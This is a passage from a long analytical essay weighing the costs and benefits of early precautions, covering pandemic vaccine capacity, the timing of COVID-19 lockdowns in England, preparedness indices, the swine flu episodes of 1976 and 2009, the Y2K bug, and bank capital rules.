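| Vaccines avert 30% of the remaining harm instead of 50% | $288 billion |
| 20% of capacity is set up for a successful vaccine, instead of 30% | $425 billion |
| Each death counts as $1 million | $399 billion |
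| Discount rate of 2% | $1,045 billion |
| Discount rate of 6% | $328 billion |
| No cap on severity | $1,255 billion |

Waiting is the better choice only if the model's assumptions change drastically, for example if pandemics are twenty times less likely than it assumes. But several assumptions could be wrong at once. One of the less plausible is that drug companies will rent the idle factories between pandemics, covering 70% of the factories' cost. The programme's mRNA factories alone could make 16 billion doses a year, more than twice the world's peak rate during COVID-19, and manufacturers were reportedly closing some of that existing capacity soon afterwards because demand had fallen. Without any rent, the model's equations give a gain of about $400 billion. If pandemics are also half as likely as assumed and vaccines avert only 30% of the remaining harm, the gain falls to about $50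 billion, which is small for a programme of this size.

A smaller programme would be a safer purchase. Half the capacity would cost $30 billion up front, half as much as the full programme, and yield a gain of $303 billion, 60% of the full programme's gain.

Countries do not need to wait for a global agreement. The United States would gain $61 billion by acting alone, and Brazil would gain $15 billion. Each would also compete less for scarce vaccine once a pandemic began. This would help its neighbours, so every government has some incentive to let others pay.

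Reserving existing factories costs much less than building new ones. The European Union agreed to pay about €160 million a year for the right to 325 million doses a year in an emergency, or roughly €0.50 a dose. If the reservation saved €12 a dose in one year of a pandemic, it would break even on price alone if the chance of a pandemic were about 4% a year. Earlier delivery would be worth far more to Europeans than the lower price. But a reservation increases the world's supply only if the fee keeps a factory open or pays for a new one. Otherwise, Europe gets its doses earlier by making other buyers wait longer.

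### A vaccine in a hundred days

Extra factories are of little use until someone has developed a vaccine that works. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, therefore proposed in 2021 to develop vaccines within 100 days, about a third of the time it took for COVID-19. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) estimated what this "100 Days Mission" would have achieved in 2020. The researchers fitted an epidemic model to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China, and then simulated starting vaccination on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than in reality. In the model, the earlier start prevented 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 57% of the total. CEPI paid for the study, although the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it.

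The estimate assumes that each country's vaccination campaign would have gone the same way, but sooner. Manufacturers would have had to produce as many doses in the spring of 2020 as they did the following winter, with nearly eight months less to prepare, so the mission would have needed something like the spare factories that Glennerster and colleagues propose.

The figure of 8.33 million also assumes that governments would have kept their restrictions in place for as long as they did. If they had instead lifted them once enough people were vaccinated, earlier vaccination in the model prevents 5.76 million deaths and shortens restrictions by an average of 70 days per country. This estimate may be more useful, since governments did use vaccination to lift restrictions. Barnsley and colleagues point out that earlier vaccination could also have changed which variants of the virus evolved, for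 better or worse.

They value the years of life saved at $14.35 trillion in the scenario with unchanged restrictions, assuming the pandemic is certain to happen. Glennerster and colleagues expect 105 years between pandemics of this size, so the benefit averages about $137 billion a year. That would still justify a large research budget, but the study does not estimate the mission's cost or its chance of success.

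For some viruses, vaccine doses may be ready on the first day of a pandemic. CEPI's *New study shows all-in-one coronavirus vaccines could save millions of lives* describes vaccines that would work against a whole group of coronaviruses, including the ones that caused SARS and COVID-19, but not against influenza. Governments could store them and give them to the most vulnerable people while scientists develop a vaccine for the specific virus.

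### Emergency vaccination in 210 outbreaks

Emergency vaccination can prevent many cases and deaths even when it begins after an outbreak has started, which may at first seem a reason to wait. Researchers at the Burnet Institute in Australia worked with Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, to study 210 outbreaks of five diseases in 49 lower-income countries from 2000 to 2023. They compared each outbreak with a simulation of it without emergency vaccination. Gavi (2025) reports that emergency vaccination cut cases and deaths by nearly 60% on average and produced almost $32 billion in benefits, or about $150 million per outbreak, before subtracting the cost of the response.

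| Disease | Reduction in cases | Reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever | 98% | 99% |
| Ebola | 77% | 76% |
| Measles | 59% | 52% |
| Cholera | 28% | 36% |
| Meningitis | 27% | 28% |

But the vaccines in these campaigns already existed, and Gavi now pays for global stockpiles of the vaccines for four of the five diseases. The yellow fever stockpile dates from the start of the century. A health ministry facing an outbreak could so request finished doses instead of bidding for them or waiting for trials. The campaigns were emergency responses that relied on preparedness.

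When the West African Ebola epidemic began in 2014, no approved vaccine existed. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people and cost the region an estimated $53 billion, more than the benefits of all 210 vaccination campaigns together. In seven later outbreaks with a vaccine available, vaccination cut deaths by about three quarters. The comparison with West Africa is loose, because the later outbreaks differed in other ways and health workers had learned from the earlier epidemic.

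The study cannot show how much of the success was due to the stockpiles, because its simulations compare emergency vaccination with none at all, rather than with a campaign that has to find doses after the outbreak begins. The measles results suggest that a dedicated stockpile is not always necessary. Gavi does not list a global measles stockpile among those it funds, yet emergency vaccination still halved measles deaths, probably because manufacturers make the vaccine continuously for routine use. For cholera and meningitis, where few people had protection from earlier vaccination, the researchers found that a fast response was critical, so stockpiles should help most against these diseases. Gavi was raising money for its stockpiles when it published these results, so it had an interest in presenting them favorably.

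These outbreaks were also far more frequent than pandemics. The study covers almost nine a year, counting only outbreaks that had enough data and involved emergency vaccination. Stored yellow fever vaccine will probably be used before it expires, so its break-even probability is easy to meet. If a pandemic comes once a century, gowns stored for it would expire and need replacing many times before anyone needed them.

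## What a delay costs while an outbreak is growing

In the spring of 2020 there was no COVID-19 vaccine, so governments could slow the disease only by keeping people apart. Many European governments ordered lockdowns within two or three weeks of one another. Even a one-week difference mattered, because infections were doubling every three or four days.

### How a week multiplies an outbreak

If infections double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by 2^(d/T). With a doubling time of three and a half days, 1,000 infections become 4,000 after a week and 16,000 after two. A week's delay multiplies infections by about 5 if they double every three days and by about 3.4 if they double every four. The same lockdown, imposed later, starts from a much larger outbreak, and the deaths that follow rise roughly in proportion.

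Outbreaks also tend to shrink more slowly than they grow. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, fitted growth rates to confirmed cases in England. New cases rose by about 21% a day at first and by 6% a day once the government had asked people to keep their distance, then fell by 4% a day under lockdown. A week of growth at 21% a day multiplies new cases by 3.8, and it takes 33 days of lockdown to reverse that if cases fall by 4% a day.

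Governments see only an earlier stage of the outbreak. If 1% of infections are fatal and death comes about three weeks after infection, the first death suggests that about 100 people caught the virus three weeks before. At 21% growth a day, those 100 infections have become about 5,500 by the time of that death. England recorded its first death on 5 March 2020 and had too few tests to find most infected people. openDemocracy's *UK was ‘at least a week late’ with first Covid lockdown* reported that Christopher Wormald, the top civil servant at the health department, told the official inquiry that the lockdown was "at least a week late" but that the decision had been "completely rational" given what officials knew.

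### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

In its second report, published in November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry summed up the decisions of the country's four governments as "too little, too late". The British government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. According to the Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, there would have been about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July if the lockdown had begun a week earlier. The Inquiry also found that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if restrictions had begun sooner. Heather Hallett, the former judge who led the Inquiry, said in her statement on the *Module 2 Report* that by 23 March the governments had to impose a lockdown, but only because of their own earlier failures.

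The figure of 23,000 comes from a model in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The model divided the population of each of seven English regions by age and stage of infection, with separate groups for care homes and hospital wards. The researchers fitted it to records of deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds and test results, then reran the first wave with different lockdown dates. Locking down a week earlier cut deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400), while locking down a week later raised them to 132,800. The later start therefore added about 84,000 deaths, compared with the 23,000 that the earlier start prevented. The delay raised deaths by the largest percentage where the outbreak was at its earliest stage, with an increase of 248% in the North East and Yorkshire compared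 with 117% in London.

In February 2026 Britain's statistics regulator criticised the Inquiry for stating that modelling had "established" this reduction in deaths (Humpherson, 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). Humpherson had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the simulation moved the voluntary measures a week earlier, as well as the lockdown. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate for voluntary measures on about 9 March followed by a lockdown on about 16 March. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive, but said the point about voluntary measures did not change the Inquiry's position, which rested on all the evidence it had heard.

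With the growth rates that Arnold and colleagues found, taking both steps a week earlier cuts cases by 74%. Moving only the lockdown a week earlier cuts them by about 37%, because cases were already growing much more slowly in the week before it.

### Other estimates

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) asked the same question about American counties in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*. They used reported infections, deaths and data on people's movements to estimate how transmission fell in each county between 15 March and 3 May 2020, then simulated the same changes happening one or two weeks earlier. The table gives their results as Arnold and colleagues summarise them.

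| Estimate | One week earlier | Two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues, England to 1 July | 47% fewer deaths | Not estimated |
| Arnold and colleagues, England to 1 June | 74% fewer cases, 34,000 fewer deaths | 93% fewer cases, 43,000 fewer deaths |
| Pei, Kandula and Shaman, United States to 3 May | 57% fewer infections, 54% fewer deaths | 89% fewer infections and deaths |

Models of other countries give similar results. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* cites a Chinese estimate of about 41,000 cases if restrictions had come five days earlier and 352,000 if they had come five days later.

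These studies support one another less than they appear to. Each assumes that people would have responded to earlier measures just as they did to the real ones, and under that assumption, the growth rate determines most of the result. The American study also cannot show which measures mattered, because it treats all restrictions as one package, as the Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium, a reviewing project at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out. The Compendium also noted that the study applies mainly to densely populated areas.

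### Had people already changed their behaviour?

The most detailed criticism of the English model is Wood and Wit's *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns* (2021). R is the average number of people whom each infected person infects, and an outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. Knock and colleagues had allowed the trend in transmission to change only on selected dates, mostly those of government decisions. These included the lockdown, but not the advice of 13 March to isolate with symptoms or the closure of schools and pubs on 20 March. Wood and Wit rebuilt the model with a curve that could bend at any date to fit the data, and corrected some assumptions about how quickly people fall ill. In their version, R had probably fallen below 1 some days before the lockdown began.

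Wood and Wit conclude that the original model is not a sound basis for estimating deaths under different lockdown dates. They also found the comparison flawed because the fitting method repeatedly adjusts the simulated epidemic towards the recorded data, while the simulation of an earlier lockdown gets no such adjustment. This may help explain why Knock and colleagues found a much smaller effect than the growth rate alone would suggest. Wood and Wit's own estimate of R is also uncertain because it relies on the same basic model, and they acknowledge that most of the simplifications they criticise affect their results too.

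If Wood and Wit are right, the lockdown order mattered less than the Inquiry believed, because the milder measures caused most of the reduction in spread. Starting those measures a week earlier, while cases were growing by 21% a day, would still have saved many lives. A more serious difficulty is that people may have stayed at home because the news from Italian hospitals frightened them, so the same advice on 9 March, when there had been few deaths in Britain, might have had less effect.

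The dispute also shows a tension between the Inquiry's two main findings. In the model that produced the 23,000 estimate, only full lockdowns reliably brought R below 1. Arnold and colleagues likewise found that cases still grew by 6% a day under voluntary distancing, doubling every twelve days. In either case, starting the voluntary measures sooner would have gained time, but the country would still have needed a lockdown unless health workers could have used that time to trace and isolate the remaining cases. Wood and Wit's results make it more plausible that lighter measures could have been enough, but also undermine the 23,000 estimate.

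Studies that compare real places give less clear results about timing than simulations do. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the date of an order had only a modest effect, about one day, on how long cases and deaths took to peak, although the effect was much stronger in regions that acted late. However, the time to the peak is a poor guide to the number of deaths, because a small outbreak and a large one can peak on the same day.

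### Does early action only postpone deaths?

An earlier lockdown leaves more people without immunity, and they can catch the virus later. Knock and colleagues warn that locking down earlier could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had also brought the autumn restrictions forward. They estimate that R was 0.88 during England's second lockdown, in November 2020, and would have been 1.05 without immunity from earlier infections. If the first wave had been much smaller, the November restrictions might therefore have failed to shrink the outbreak. The figure of 23,000 deaths leaves out this effect because it covers only deaths up to 1 July.

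But a postponed infection was less likely to kill. In England, the share of infections that were fatal fell from 1.00% to 0.79% over the first wave, as doctors learned to treat the disease and hospitals came under less strain. By that measure, moving 1,000 infections from the start of the wave to its end would have prevented about two deaths. Vaccination, which began in December, made postponing infections for longer far more valuable.

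Postponing an outbreak is worth less when no treatment or vaccine is on the way and people will accept strict measures only once, for a few weeks. If a government uses those weeks when hardly anyone is infected, it may face nearly the same outbreak afterwards. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, which models this problem, cautions that a measure people seem unable to sustain may prove sustainable if the disease is deadlier than expected. A single national start date can also be too early for some places and too late for others, so Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, simulated twelve-week restrictions with both national and county start dates.

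### What restrictions cost, and whether an early start shortens them

Lockdowns also did great harm. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 3 October 2023* (2023), the Inquiry's lawyer lists mental illness, damage to children's education, untreated disease and a 10% fall in GDP in 2020. Wood and Wit add that economic shocks can shorten lives. They estimate that the British population lost at least 9 million years of life after the 2008 financial crisis, compared with about 3 million for a COVID-19 epidemic with minimal restrictions. The 9 million figure is based on a widening gap in life expectancy between richer and poorer areas, and how much of that gap the crisis caused is open to dispute.

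The British body that assesses medicines usually approves a new drug if it costs no more than £30,000 per year of life gained. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) applies this limit to the restrictions, which may have saved around 300,000 lives. If each person saved gained about ten years, those years would be worth £90 billion, compared with roughly £220 billion for 10% of British GDP. Some of that output would have been lost anyway, because customers stayed at home and world trade fell, but the comparison is a serious argument against long restrictions.

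The cost of restrictions is a weaker argument against imposing them early, because an early start may reduce the total time spent under them. Arnold and colleagues calculated how long England would have needed to bring daily cases down to their level on 1 June, when the full lockdown ended. Starting all the measures a week earlier would have cut the lockdown from 69 days to 35, ending it in the third week of April. This assumes that ministers would have lifted the lockdown as soon as cases were low enough, but none of the UK's four governments had an exit strategy when it began.

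Real cases of early action leading to shorter restrictions are harder to find. The best British example is from the autumn of 2020. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures, cases grew more gradually and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that season. England kept weak restrictions despite warnings and went into a second national lockdown on 5 November. Wales was advised on 5 October to tighten its rules but did not start its two-week lockdown until 23 October. The comparison covers only three nations, which differed in other ways, and Scotland's advantage did not last. When the more contagious Alpha variant spread that winter, all four UK governments acted late and returned to lockdown restrictions.

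These figures give a rough value for preparedness that speeds up a response, such as the testing capacity that Britain lacked. If each prevented death saves ten years of life, valued at £30,000 a year, preventing 23,000 deaths is worth £6.9 billion. If a pandemic like COVID-19 comes once in 105 years, as Glennerster and colleagues estimate, the benefit averages £66 million a year. If a shorter lockdown also avoided a tenth of the lost output, that would add about £210 million a year. On these assumptions, most of the benefit of acting a week sooner would come from the shorter lockdown.

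### Harms that grow and harms that do not

The argument for acting quickly depends on each case causing further cases. A bank run can grow in a similar way, because savers who see others withdrawing their money do the same. An oil leak does not grow this way. The Deepwater Horizon well leaked for about 87 days, and if the oil flowed at a steady rate, sealing the well a week sooner would have kept about 8% of it out of the sea. An explosion does most of its damage within seconds, before emergency services can respond, though a faster response can still help the injured.

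The harm from a delay also depends on how fast the infection spreads. If cases double only once a year, a week's delay adds just over 1% to their number, and a government has time to study the infection for months. Growth also slows once there are far fewer people left to infect. England was still far from that point in December 2020, when between 8% and 22% of people in each region had caught the virus.

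Once R falls below 1 and an outbreak starts to shrink, a few days more or less make much less difference. Knock and colleagues estimate that keeping England's first lockdown for two more weeks would have prevented 8,300 deaths by December. That is about 600 deaths for each extra day, compared with about 3,300 for each day earlier the lockdown could have started.

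## Precautions against the wrong threat and alarms that proved false

A government that takes precautions early can waste money if the crisis never comes, or if it comes in a form the precautions do not fit. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread, and Britain's plans for an influenza pandemic were poorly suited to COVID-19.

A bad fit raises the break-even probability. If a measure works against only a share f of the crises that might come, it saves f(W − E) on average instead of W − E, and acting early is cheaper only when

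p > (rK + m) / (f(W − E))

The measure in the earlier example broke even when the chance of a crisis was 0.7% a year. If it works in only two thirds of crises, it breaks even at 1.05%. A more general measure that worked in every crisis would save 50% more on average, so it could cost 50% more and still give the same return.

### Planning for influenza

Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's risk assessments contained two scenarios for a new infectious disease, one far larger than the other.

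| Assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

COVID-19 killed more than 225,000 people in Britain by the official count. Officials had modelled the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. They therefore planned to trace and isolate contacts only in small outbreaks, and the four English centres set up for dangerous airborne infections had eight beds between them. The risk assessments also mentioned a national plan for SARS, but when the Inquiry asked for it, the government could not produce one.

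Influenza was still a reasonable priority. By Hallett's figures, about 409,000 people in Britain died in respiratory pandemics between 1889 and 2010. Influenza certainly caused two thirds of those deaths, and the rest came from the "Russian flu" of the 1890s, which may have been a coronavirus. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit, told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. Hallett accepts that influenza was the largest predictable risk but argues that SARS and the related disease MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. An exercise in 2003 had already pointed to the need for contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity.

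Planners could have done better without predicting the next virus, because laboratories that can expand testing quickly and staff who can trace contacts are useful against many diseases. The government's chief scientific and medical advisers both recommended such general capabilities to the Inquiry. Stored goods can be useful against fewer diseases, as with the protective equipment stockpile, which held almost no gowns.

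The phrase "wrong pandemic" also understates the problem. The government's 2011 strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of them would die if no treatment worked, or 837,500 people in a population of 67 million. It treated containment as almost certainly impossible and aimed to cope with up to 315,000 extra deaths in fifteen weeks. Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, told the Inquiry that planning to cope with a pandemic instead of containing it was a bigger error than preparing for influenza. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he inherited, and he had left it in place for a year and a half, but its text supports his claim. On his account, the plan would have served Britain badly in a severe influenza pandemic too. The assumption that containment would fail was more defensible for influenza, which passes from one person to the next faster than the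 first strains of COVID-19 did and leaves less time to trace contacts.

When COVID-19 arrived, ministers abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown. Hallett concludes that the cost of not preparing "vastly" outweighs the cost of preparing, and cites an estimate that the government spent more than £376 billion on the pandemic. She does not calculate how much of that better plans would have saved. Because her inquiry began with a disaster, it has the same selection bias as other case studies.

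### Did better-prepared countries have fewer deaths?

Before 2020, British officials' confidence had outside support. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain was near the top. According to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, Jenny Harries, then England's deputy chief medical officer, called the country an "international exemplar" in preparedness at an early press conference.

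Early tests of the index found a correlation in the wrong direction, with higher-scoring countries reporting more deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared scores with reported deaths per million people up to July 2020 and found a weak correlation of 0.31. This was partly because of the cut-off date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger countries of the European Union and Britain, higher scores went with more deaths at first (a correlation of 0.52), had no relationship with deaths by the end of 2020, and went with fewer deaths by July 2021 (−0.55).

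Reported deaths are also a poor measure for this purpose. A country with good laboratories scores well on the index and finds more of its COVID-19 deaths. Rich countries tend to score well too, and they have more old people, who were much more likely to die if infected. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrects for these two problems in turn. The table gives the difference in death rates for a 10% higher score among countries with similar incomes, 300 days after each country's first case.

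| Death rate used | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for missing deaths | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made similar corrections for 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, as estimated by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle. For each country they then calculated

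mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ (uᵢ × nᵢ)

where uᵢ is the American COVID-19 death rate in age group i and nᵢ is the number of people of that age in the country. A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as the country would have had at American death rates. The worldwide average was 1.79. Among countries with similar incomes, each extra 5 points on the index went with a ratio 0.21 lower, which is about 12% of the average.

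*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) had found no meaningful link in 177 countries. Like the other study, it corrected for age and missing deaths using IHME estimates, but the two differ in other ways.

One difference between the studies is that Bollyky and colleagues tested infections per person and the share of infections that were fatal separately, while Ledesma and colleagues tested deaths, which combine the two. If preparedness cut infections by 10% and the fatal share by 10%, deaths would fall by 19%, and a statistical test might detect that larger effect but miss both smaller ones. Excess deaths can also include people who died because hospitals could not treat their other illnesses.

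Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for many more conditions, including altitude, season, smoking, air pollution and body weight, whereas Ledesma and colleagues adjusted only for age and income. Extra adjustments can remove a false link, but they can also hide a real one if the conditions partly result from good public health policy. Neither study shows which of these differences matters most.

The positive result also depends on IHME's estimates of deaths. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced them with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link disappeared. For countries that score below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the World Health Organization's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two sources rely too much on reported deaths, which can be far too low. In Zambia, for example, a study of bodies found about ten times as many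 COVID-19 deaths as the official count. Ledesma and colleagues may be right, but IHME also had to model deaths in most of these countries because nobody had counted them. The result therefore depends on which model is most accurate for the countries with the poorest data.

The link also misses the significance threshold that Ledesma and colleagues set. Because they tested 57 measures, some of which would look significant by chance, they lowered their threshold for a p-value from 0.05 to 0.0009. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real link.) The p-value for the overall score, after adjusting for income, was 0.0015. Three of the eight authors work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

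Of the index's six categories, only "risk environment" met the threshold after the adjustment for income and kept its link with all three sets of death estimates. It includes effective government, inequality and public confidence, which few people would call pandemic preparations. Bollyky and colleagues similarly found that countries where people trusted one another had fewer infections. If the link is causal, raising trust everywhere to at least the Danish level would have prevented about 40% of infections worldwide. Whether it is causal is very uncertain, since trusting countries also tend to have less corruption and less inequality.

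Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided the problem of uncounted deaths by studying only the 59 countries with complete monthly records and index scores. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when they separated advanced from emerging economies, and within each group it was not statistically significant in most years. Much of the apparent benefit of preparedness may therefore come from national wealth and stability. But splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect hard to detect, and the sample contains few poor countries, where basic laboratories might help most.

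These studies cannot be used to estimate W − E, the saving in the break-even formula. The index counts plans and resources and was not designed to predict deaths in a particular pandemic. Britain's score included credit for a strategy that ministers dropped within weeks. The United States had the highest score, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries that Ledesma and colleagues studied had lower mortality ratios.

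### Swine flu in 1976 and 2009

In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a new influenza virus that scientists thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that it had infected about 230 soldiers. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress also made the government responsible for claims of injury. Vaccination began in October. In December officials halted it because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is usually temporary but can kill. The virus never spread beyond the base, but the vaccine caused about one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in total.

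This was clearly a false alarm, but the vaccine may still have been a good purchase. The $135 million is worth roughly $800 million today. If the chance of a pandemic was only 2%, the vaccine would have broken even by saving $40 billion in a pandemic, or about 2,800 lives at the American value of $14.1 million each. The influenza pandemic of 1957 killed about 116,000 Americans. A government that buys protection against 2% risks should expect 49 out of 50 such purchases to look unnecessary afterwards.

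Giving people the vaccine was harder to justify than buying it. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the American health department in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticised officials for treating manufacture and vaccination as a single decision. The government could have stored the vaccine until the virus appeared somewhere else. Officials had feared that influenza would cross the country faster than they could vaccinate people, a serious concern in March but a much weaker one by October, after months without another outbreak.

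The swine flu of 2009 became a pandemic, but a mild one. Britain recorded 457 deaths, and its hospitals left many of their stored vaccines and much of their protective equipment unused. Britain had also bought antiviral drugs for a severe pandemic. According to a 2013 report by the National Audit Office, the health department spent £424 million on Tamiflu and £136 million on a similar drug, Relenza, over about seven years. It wrote off £74 million of the Tamiflu because hospitals and clinics had kept poor records of how they stored it.

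The low death toll in 2009 is weak evidence of whether the stockpile was worth buying, because the government had bought it for a much worse pandemic. The £560 million comes to about £80 million a year. If each death prevented is worth £300,000, as in the earlier estimate for lockdowns, the drugs had to prevent an average of about 270 deaths a year to justify their cost. If an influenza pandemic as bad as 1918 happens once in 292 years, they would have to prevent about 78,000 deaths in each one, just under a tenth of the 820,000 in the government's scenario.

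Researchers disagree about whether the drugs could do that. In 2014, Tom Jefferson and others reviewed the manufacturers' trials for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. They found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and they found no reliable evidence that it kept people out of hospital. The trials mostly enrolled otherwise healthy people with ordinary influenza, so they provided little evidence about deaths. That year, Stella Muthuri and others examined records of more than 29,000 hospital patients from the 2009 pandemic and found that the odds of death were about 19% lower among those who took such drugs. But doctors had chosen which patients to treat, and Tamiflu's manufacturer helped pay for the study.

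False alarms can also do harm later. Hallett warns that better surveillance for new diseases will produce more false alarms, and that people who hear too many may stop listening. She found that the 2009 flu pandemic gave British governments a false sense of security, because a response that had coped with a mild virus seemed ready for a severe one.

### The year-2000 computer bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. People knew when the crisis would come but not how much damage it would do. The US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on repairs, and estimates for the whole world ran from $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

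The American repairs cost about 1% of a year's national output. They were worthwhile if leaving the programs alone and fixing each one when it failed would have cost more. The true cost was lower, because some firms used the money to replace old computers that they would soon have had to replace anyway.

The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending on the Y2K bug was wasteful. Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less than the United States, Britain or Australia, yet they too had few serious failures. Many American schools and small businesses had done little and did not suffer for it. If the bug had been as dangerous as the warnings suggested, those who prepared least should have had serious problems.

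The comparison is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it understates what the repairs achieved. Countries that spent little often relied less on computers. They also benefited from repairs made elsewhere, since a software company that corrected its product for American customers could sell the same version in Italy. Countries that started late could copy tools and methods that others had paid to develop. So the comparison cannot show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

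Some of the remaining faults caused harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for several months in 2000 and gave more than 150 of them an incorrect estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Repairing the computer systems of banks, power networks and hospitals was probably well worth doing, but many firms would probably have done better to fix minor systems only when they failed.

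### How common are false alarms?

For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that someone had called a false positive, meaning regulation of a risk that was minor or did not exist. They found the cases by searching the literature on science policy and interviewing experts on regulation. They judged only four to be genuine false positives: the 1976 swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, southern corn leaf blight, and food irradiation as a danger to consumers.

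In some of the other 84 cases, the risk turned out to be real. In others, the science was still unsettled, or no regulator had acted on the warning. Some critics had considered only one of a substance's possible harms. In the remaining cases, reducing one risk had increased another.

The evidence Hansen and colleagues present is too narrow to support their conclusion that the fear of false positives is not a reasonable argument against precaution. They sampled cases in which someone had publicly accused regulators of overreacting, so the study measures how often such accusations are correct. To find how often precautions are unnecessary, researchers would have to start from a list of all precautions, including obscure rules that nobody has criticized. The study also classifies cases mainly by whether the risk was real, yet a rule against a real but tiny risk can cost far more than it saves.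 The study is more useful as a warning about famous examples of overreaction, most of which did not hold up when examined.

### Telling a success from a false alarm

A precaution that works completely looks the same as one that was never needed, because in both cases people spent money and nothing happened. SARS killed almost a tenth of the people known to have caught it worldwide, but it could look like a false alarm in Britain, which had 368 suspected cases, one confirmed infection and no deaths. In countries with large outbreaks, health workers stopped the disease by tracing contacts and isolating the sick, without a vaccine or an effective treatment. The death rate and the end of those outbreaks are strong evidence that the danger was real and the precautions worked.

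The Fort Dix virus had disappeared months before the first American received the vaccine, so the vaccine cannot explain why there was no pandemic. The 2009 virus spread widely despite the precautions and was mild even in countries with few antiviral drugs, which suggests that the virus itself was weak rather than that stockpiling worked.

Another way to test whether precautions were needed is to look at places that took none, provided they faced the same danger and did not benefit from precautions elsewhere. The countries that spent little on the year-2000 bug did not fully meet either condition. Engineers had better evidence, because they could set a computer's clock forward to January 2000 and see whether an unrepaired program failed. A firm that kept the results could tell which repairs had prevented a failure and which had been unnecessary.

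## What bank capital rules cost and what they prevent

Regulators can study past banking crises to find out which precautions work, because countries have had one every 20 to 25 years on average. They cannot stage a crisis as a test, as engineers could with the year-2000 bug. Their main precaution is a minimum capital ratio, which may make loans slightly more expensive every year. Central banks have tried to work out whether the crises it prevents would cost more than that.

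### How capital absorbs losses

Suppose a bank has lent out $100 million, of which $95 million came from depositors and bondholders and $5 million from its owners. If borrowers fail to repay $3 million, the owners' share shrinks to $2 million, and the bank can still pay everyone else in full. If they fail to repay $6 million, the bank owes more than it has. If $10 million of the $100 million had come from its owners, the bank would have survived the larger loss with $4 million of their money left.

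A bank usually gets into trouble before its capital runs out. Depositors who suspect large losses may withdraw their money, and a bank close to the legal minimum may stop lending to protect its capital ratio. If many banks stop lending at once, firms that had no part in the original losses can't borrow, and output falls.

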